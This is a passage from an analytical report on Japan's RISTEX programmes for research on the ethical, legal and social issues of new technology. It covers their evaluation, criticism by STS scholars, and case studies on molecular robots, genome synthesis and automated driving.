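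This advice is sensible, but RISTEX does not apply it to its own framework. In the same call, RISTEX recommends research that is "anticipatory, reflective, deliberative, inclusive and responsive", which is the European list of RRI dimensions with one addition. In practice, teams seem to be allowed to use Western concepts as long as they also study Japan.

### The 2023 evaluation

RInCA's self-report admits that in its first three years the programme funded no projects centred on questions of value, such as what kind of society people should want. Some researchers had proposed such work, but the selectors ranked it below proposals that named a specific problem and promised a practical result. Karasawa suggested that every few years RISTEX appoint a team, outside the normal competition, to study the social values of the time.

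RISTEX had also funded nothing on nanotechnology and materials or on "frontier" research, a policy category that covers space and the oceans. It had mentioned these fields at briefings to attract proposals, with little success. In each of the three years, more than 60% of applicants came from the humanities and social sciences, and no applicant gave either field as their speciality.

A third weakness was support after a grant ends. Some project leaders had never worked on ELSI and might drop it once their funding ended. Karasawa also doubted that individual researchers could spread their methods to other technologies without an organisation's support. A smaller problem was that nearly all applicants asked for the maximum funding, although RISTEX had invited cheaper projects to suit humanities scholars.

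In a December 2023 report published by JST, the evaluation committee praised RInCA's management, in particular the advisers, the site visits and the interviews on fundamental questions, but it could not tell what the programme was meant to achieve by the time it closed. The committee suggested that one possible goal was for JST to make attention to ELSI a formal part of its other research programmes, and told the managers to identify the obstacles.

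The committee also found few results specific to Japan, though it considered such results the most original part of the plan. It blamed this partly on RInCA's failure to study properly how Japan had handled earlier technologies, or why trials of technology assessment, some run by RISTEX itself, had not lasted. The keyword map barely reflected generative AI a year after ChatGPT appeared. The committee thought the projects' budgets large for the humanities and social sciences and wanted RISTEX to check that the money was well spent. It added that few people outside the field knew what ELSI, RRI or RInCA meant, and that only insiders were likely to pick up the programme's magazine.

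These criticisms are fair, but some of them conflict. The committee wanted both more work on values and a clearer route to practical use, yet the preference for practical use had kept the work on values out.

### The critique by Mikami and colleagues

In 2021 Koichi Mikami, Arisa Ema, Jusaku Minari and Go Yoshizawa argued that the idea of ELSI itself puts social scientists in a subordinate position. In their view, Japan's government treats ELSI as a set of problems that somebody must clear away so that society can benefit from new technology. The amended Basic Law brought the humanities and social sciences into science policy, and they expected the government to give scholars in those fields the job of clearing away the problems. These scholars would become "contributors" to innovation, when they ought to be "collaborators" who can criticise research and influence its results. Like earlier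 critics of American ELSI, Mikami and his colleagues thought this would give scientists an excuse not to think about such matters. They saw the same assumption in Moonshot and in RISTEX's new ELSI programme, which became RInCA.

They argued that STS scholars should take part and try to change the government's terms rather than boycott the funding. If STS scholars refused the money, they said, researchers from other disciplines would take it on those terms, and the refusal would look like incompetence.

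They feared failure because it had happened before. Around 2000 the government began to promote "interactive communication" between scientists and the public. This policy brought jobs and money to Japanese STS, which grew quickly. Its scholars founded a national society in 2001, and in 2005 the government paid for science communication courses at three universities. Science cafés, where researchers talk with the public informally, became popular, but an observer found that scientists and visitors learned little from each other. Much of the official programme still rested on the deficit model, which holds that objections come from ignorance, so experts need to teach the public and have no reason to listen to it. The growth of STS did not change this thinking, and a later analysis found the same belief in government policy even after the Fukushima accident.

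RInCA's rules address part of this criticism. In the 2025 call, RISTEX rejects "unidirectional public understanding activities", which the deficit model leads to. It also asks researchers to consider a technology's purpose, not only how people might come to accept it. Karasawa writes that ELSI work should not presume that a technology will be used. The question about dystopia lets a team argue that a technology should not be used.

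Other rules fit the critique well. Karasawa describes RInCA as "innovation-orientated" and says ELSI should be a navigator, not a brake. RISTEX asks for a business perspective and favours proposals that meet social or industrial needs. The selection criteria do not reward a team for concluding that a technology should be dropped, and a team that reached this conclusion might find it harder to keep the cooperation of the laboratory it was studying.

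The record also gives the critics some support. The selectors preferred practical proposals over work on values, as the four critics would have predicted, and most applicants still came from the humanities and social sciences. The results that JST listed in 2023 were mostly guidelines, lists of issues, assessment frameworks and advice to government. Much of this is useful, but JST described no case in which a project had led anyone to abandon or redesign a technology. Scientists and engineers had not simply left ELSI work to others, though. They led several of the first 17 projects, including those on molecular robots, automated driving and cutting carbon emissions.

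The four critics have themselves taken part in RISTEX's programmes. Ema had led a HITE project from 2016. Mikami held a RInCA planning study in 2020 and won a full project on engineering biology in 2024, and Minari won one on viral diseases in 2025. *ELSI / RRI Information Magazine* (郷田, 今井 and 小林, 2023) lists Yoshizawa, by then at a large auditing firm, among the producers and editors of RInCA's magazine. Their involvement is consistent with their advice to take part, and RISTEX deserves credit for funding people who criticised it in print. But STS scholars also took part in the science communication boom, and the four had warned that taking part was not enough.

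## Co-creation in three fields: molecular robots, genome synthesis and automated driving

From 2016 to 2025, RISTEX paid scientists and social scientists to work together on molecular robots, first through HITE and then through two RInCA projects. It also set up a forum on the ethics of genome synthesis and funded a RInCA project on automated driving.

### Molecular robots

Molecular robots are tiny artificial systems made of DNA, proteins and other biological molecules. They range from nanometres to micrometres in size and run on chemical energy. The field is still mostly basic research. In a final report published by JST, the molecular robot scientist Ken Komiya and colleagues predicted a market of more than 200 billion yen in the 2030s, mainly in medicine.

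The collaboration grew out of two HITE planning studies in 2016. Akihiko Konagaya, another molecular robot researcher, looked at the legal, ethical and economic questions the field raises, while Ryuma Shineha designed a prototype platform where different groups could decide together what to discuss. The two teams merged. According to JST, their biggest problem was getting scientists and students to take up ELSI and RRI. Many did not know the ideas, and quite a few saw them as an obstacle to research. The merged team explained ELSI in a textbook for young researchers and drafted ethical principles for molecular robotics, which the field's scientists then revised and published.

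Even willing scientists found it harder than expected to imagine the risks of a technology that barely existed. Komiya's team therefore suggested starting with the benefits. Scientists would draw up a roadmap to the best future they could think of and identify the ELSI as they worked out how to get there. This makes it easier for scientists to join in, but it assumes that the technology ought to succeed.

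Shineha's RInCA project ran from September 2020 to March 2024 and compared molecular robotics with regenerative medicine, genome editing, synthetic biology and neuroscience. Komiya's project ran from October 2021 to March 2025 and dealt only with molecular robots. Each project received just over 40 million yen in direct costs. Members of Koichi Mikami's 2020 planning study joined Komiya's team because the two groups found their work complementary. Shineha's team met the molecular robot scientists online for about an hour most Tuesdays.

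Komiya wanted to show what "researchers' autonomy" could look like today. In JST's *分子ロボット技術の社会実装に関するRRIコミュニケーション実践の企画調査* (2021), a summary of an earlier planning study, Komiya criticised communication that begins only when it is too late to turn back, because by then it can only persuade. Komiya proposed that scientists, rather than social scientists, run a dialogue that might sometimes lead researchers to turn back.

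The first dialogues were with farmers in Tokachi, a district of Hokkaido. The region had already been through damaging rumours about mad cow disease and a dispute over an ordinance on genetically modified crops. Komiya's team held the workshops online because of COVID-19, and it also ran similar ones with non-farmers for comparison. The team thought it had gained the participants' trust but noticed that they distrusted an unfamiliar technology. In fiscal 2021 it held another workshop with people in farming, this time about molecular robots that can edit genes. Farmers and researchers disagreed about this use, so the next year the team discussed it at a public event that included company researchers and an expert on agricultural ethics.

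Shineha's team sorted what people had said in the 2020 dialogues into 18 "issue frames". In the project's final report, *萌芽的科学技術をめぐる RRI アセスメントの体系化と実装*, Shineha explains that some frames apply to science in general and others only to molecular robots. The scientists particularly liked one called the "life course" of a molecular robot, which sets out the issues at each stage of its existence. Other frames connect the robots with older disputes over genetic modification and food safety, to help the scientists anticipate similar objections.

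Both teams also presented the subject at Miraikan, a science museum in Tokyo, and at science festivals. Visitors talked with molecular robot scientists beside explanatory panels and, at the museum, a virtual-reality model of DNA that especially helped children. A project funded by the Toyota Foundation took part in the museum work, so RISTEX shares the credit for it.

| Event | Days | Visitors |
|---|---|---|
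| Miraikan, trial sessions in fiscal 2021 | 4 | About 200 at each of two sessions |
| Miraikan, June 2022 | 4 | 100–150 a day |
| Science Agora festival, November 2022 | 2 | About 80 a day |
| Science festival in Akihabara, October 2023 | 3 | No figure given |

Shineha's team filmed the conversations at Miraikan. Visitors could assume that the scientists knew their subject, but the scientists had to use clues such as age and education to guess how much each visitor knew. The team studied when these guesses worked and when they caused misunderstandings. Komiya's team noticed that words like "living" and "natural" seemed to mean different things in the laboratory and in everyday life. In 2023 it put visitors' most common worries on illustrated panels, so that later visitors could start from them. Some conversations went deeper as a result, but the panels steered others towards particular topics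 or made them too long.

Sho Morishita, an anthropologist on Shineha's team, studied the project itself to check whether humanities scholars lose their critical distance when they become "ELSI researchers", the "ELSIfication" that worried CRDS. Morishita's work suggested that scholars need to feel they are using their own expertise. In some cases, though, their presence was important even when they found the role unsatisfying.

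The scientists also disagreed with one another. In long interviews, they described the relation between life and machines in different ways. At an online round table in March 2022, four leading researchers had different views of the search for the origin of life, and even identified to different degrees with the idea of a "molecular robot". This complicates a project on researchers' autonomy, because researchers in the field may have no single view to express.

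Shineha's online platform, NutShell, failed. It ran too slowly for frequent use, and similar services appeared during the pandemic. The team instead tested Discord, an existing chat service, with seven of its own members.

### What changed in molecular robotics

The clearest change is in the field's rules. Shineha's team and the scientists began drafting a guideline for basic research to cover the issues they had collected from citizens and researchers. Komiya's team completed it, meeting every two weeks. A separate working group, which met monthly with medical ethicists, drafted a guideline for medicines. In 2016 many of the scientists had barely heard of ELSI, and by 2025 their field had ethical principles and a research guideline.

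It is less certain that the guideline affects what researchers do. Komiya's team reported that the field had accepted it to some extent. In the evaluation that JST published in May 2025, Karasawa and the programme's advisers judged the project's results sufficient but could not tell how widely researchers had taken up the guideline. They also thought the team had left the meaning of "researchers' autonomy" unclear and had not evaluated its method of dialogue, and they wanted more work on dual use.

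Neither Shineha nor the evaluators of Komiya's project describe any experiment that scientists altered or dropped because of the dialogues. The closest case followed a two-day workshop on Awaji Island in December 2023, where scientists visited an organic farm and then discussed farming with members of the public. Komiya's team came away with the new goal of combining organic methods with "smart" farming that uses drones and robots, and doing without chemical fertilisers and pesticides. Its members joined a university consortium on smart farming and began to connect an organic farm with a high-tech one. The discussion influenced what the scientists worked on by helping them find a use for molecular robots. None of these examples involved turning back, which Komiya had allowed for in 2021.

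Scientists also have little career incentive to do this work, because it does not count in research evaluations. Komiya's team raised the problem, and the evaluators suggested that ELSI and RRI activities should count. But the six young researchers Shineha lists from Shineha's own team all went on to further university posts, at least three of which were permanent or tenure-track. Shineha also found that young scholars had more trouble entering an unfamiliar field than project leaders expected, and that they needed more chances to fail safely.

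### Shineha's other four fields

Shineha's team applied many of the same methods to the other fields and analysed 37,009 newspaper articles on the life sciences. Twenty people discussed genome-edited food in February 2021 and often asked whether it was "natural". In a follow-up, 12 people brought pictures of vegetables that seemed natural or unnatural to them, and the team concluded that people use "unnatural" to express unease about new technology. Shineha reported in 2021 that participants in workshops on regenerative medicine worried that longer healthy lives would mean more years of work. That concern is a matter of pension and welfare policy, which a safety review of the treatments would not cover.

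People in all the fields were concerned with managing high expectations, but their priorities for regulation differed by field. A general ELSI checklist would therefore miss many field-specific concerns.

The neuroscience work, much of which began under HITE, came closest to government policy. Japan's communications ministry funded a project to write a guideline for AI that infers what people perceive from their brain activity, and Shineha's team contributed its findings. This shows that officials used the research, but Shineha does not identify which parts of the guideline came from it.

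### Genome synthesis

Scientists in molecular robotics took up ELSI voluntarily, but in genome synthesis the government called for it. In March 2018 the science ministry set a research objective on making DNA on the scale of whole genomes, for use in medicine and in producing materials, and called for work on ELSI alongside the science. JST then chose 17 scientific projects to fund, seven under CREST and ten under PRESTO.

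RISTEX set up the Forum on genome ethics alongside these projects. According to JST, its members come from the humanities and social sciences, the natural sciences and industry. Since fiscal 2018 the forum has surveyed overseas trends, regulation, past ELSI cases, biosecurity and laboratories open to the public. It began holding joint workshops and seminars with CREST and PRESTO only in fiscal 2021, three years after the ministry set the objective.

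RISTEX then mapped the issues and how they relate to one another. In fiscal 2023 it examined two of the scientific projects in detail and interviewed groups of citizens to include non-expert views. These studies brought ELSI work close to particular experiments, but JST does not report that either project changed as a result.

### Osaka University's policy workshops

While RISTEX was preparing the forum, a team led by Hideyuki Hirakawa at Osaka University held three workshops on genome science. They were part of STiPS, a training programme run by Osaka and Kyoto universities with support from the science ministry. Hirakawa's team was developing tools to help officials spot ELSI when planning policy, and had already tried them on personal data and space exploration. STiPS's *2018年度 政策立案ワークショップ（ゲノム）の記録* (2020) records the discussions in detail.

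| Workshop | Participants | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, September 2018 | 22 | Draw lessons for genome synthesis from earlier technologies |
| Tokyo, November 2018 | 13 | Predict uses and issues over the next 10 to 30 years, and choose which to discuss with genome scientists |
| Osaka, January 2019 | 15 | Discuss gene therapy for muscular dystrophy, a fleshier sea bream and a potato without toxins |

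Most people at the Tokyo workshops were ELSI researchers and officials, and only one genome scientist attended. Hirakawa's team brought in more scientists for the Osaka workshop. Participants were allowed to repeat what they had heard, but not to identify who had said it.

In September they filled in a table for each past technology, listing the difficulty it met, the type of problem and the people involved. Every group brought up genetically modified food. Participants thought it had failed to win people over because it helped producers but offered consumers little. One group contrasted genomics with engineering, saying that engineers can release an early version of a product and improve it later, but life scientists cannot simply call off a failed trial that involves people or their food.

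At the next workshop, participants observed that many genome-editing researchers had not lived through the dispute over genetic modification and tended to be optimistic, while those who had were extremely cautious. They also discussed how to interest scientists in ELSI. Leading figures could invite their colleagues, but those working in laboratories might feel ordered to attend. Another group suggested asking scientists about their hopes before raising ELSI.

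In Osaka, the gene therapy group complained that each scandal added more forms to fill in, and wanted ethics to be more than a procedure. The potato group considered whether consumers needed to know about the genome editing. Some thought people might accept it without being told. Others warned of a backlash if the public found out, or argued that people should be free to avoid such food. The group also doubted that anyone, including social scientists, would seem neutral, and proposed a shared platform for people with different views.

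Much of this was about how to win acceptance, an aim that STS scholars had criticised in government policy. The choice of participants was probably part of the reason. One participant said afterwards that the voice of ordinary citizens had been missing. Hirakawa's team had planned a workshop for the public, with an illustrated guide, but ran out of time. The offices of RISTEX and of CREST and PRESTO had taken a long time to coordinate with each other, although all belong to JST. The team worked informally with RISTEX on the Tokyo workshops and organised the Osaka one without it.

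STiPS concluded that university researchers can do little to make such bodies cooperate, and that ministries and funders should require an ELSI review early in their own planning. It did not report that any research project or rule had changed because of the workshops.

### Automated driving

Kimihiko Nakano, a professor at the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science, led a RInCA project on automated driving from September 2020 to March 2024. It received about 44 million yen for direct costs. Japan was already testing automated vehicles on its roads, so the project's questions were more immediate than those about molecular robots.

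In a plan that JST published in January 2021, Nakano's team proposed to run an automated bus between a university campus and the nearest station, and to collect information from other trials around the country. The team would discuss safety, responsibility, fairness and privacy with citizens and other interested groups. It would also study how Japan came to accept ordinary cars, and develop a way to settle disputes and pay compensation after accidents using objective evidence.

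The team also wanted to help citizens understand the technology properly and to propose ways for society to accept it, which is close to the deficit model. According to JST's final evaluation of the project, the RISTEX programme told the team not to concentrate on issues that take acceptance for granted. It asked the team to work more deeply on ethics and to consider how the technology itself might change. It also suggested using folklore studies and historical sociology to find out what shapes people's attitudes to moving around.

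The team seems to have taken up at least the last suggestion. The 2021 summary of the plan does not mention folklore or historical sociology, but both appear in JST's *Building the method for social implementation of automated driving technology*, an undated project description that is probably later. If so, RISTEX changed the plan for the ELSI research, though not the plan for the vehicles.

In *Automated Driving Technology and ELSI* (2022), Haruka Tsutsui, a philosopher of technology at Nakano's institute, introduced two European reports on the ethics of automated driving and discussed who is responsible for an accident. Tsutsui also asked whether society needs to accept the technology, not only how to bring about acceptance.

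Nakano and Tsutsui also contributed to national policy advice. Nakano was a secretary of the Science Council of Japan's committee on automated driving, and Tadashi Kobayashi of RISTEX was a member. Shineha and Tsutsui spoke to one of its subcommittees in 2022. In 2023 Tsutsui helped with an opinion on ELSI, and that September the council issued a full recommendation on automated driving.

In the opinion, the Science Council of Japan called non-technical issues "very important", but defined ELSI as non-technical issues that must be solved before a new technology enters society. This definition is narrower than what RISTEX had asked of Nakano, because it assumes the technology will be introduced. Having members in common gave the project a way to influence the council, but does not show that the council adopted the project's ideas, or that any traffic law or vehicle changed because of the project.

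### Osaka University and Mercari

Companies have also taken an interest in ELSI. Osaka University's ELSI centre has carried out joint research with mercari R4D, Mercari's research arm, since 2020. *The Role of Humanities and Social Sciences Researchers in Industry-Academia Joint Research* (Shikano, Higo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the collaboration developed and what scholars from these fields contributed. Shineha and mercari R4D's Makoto Tago are among the co-authors, so the paper is an account by people who took part.

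Shineha describes the collaboration as the centre's own joint research. It is not a RInCA project, though it uses methods from the RInCA project. Tago spoke at a RInCA event in 2022 on how ethical conduct can make a data business more competitive, and at another in October 2024, according to mercari R4D's *R4D Director Makoto Tago Presents at RInCA Cross Talk 2024*. These talks show that the company and RISTEX were in contact, but not that RISTEX started or paid for the research. Mercari's willingness to continue the work for several years is better evidence of commercial interest than a talk or a single workshop. The work included the ethics guidelines that CRDS mentioned, but Shikano and colleagues do not claim in their summary that the work changed a product.
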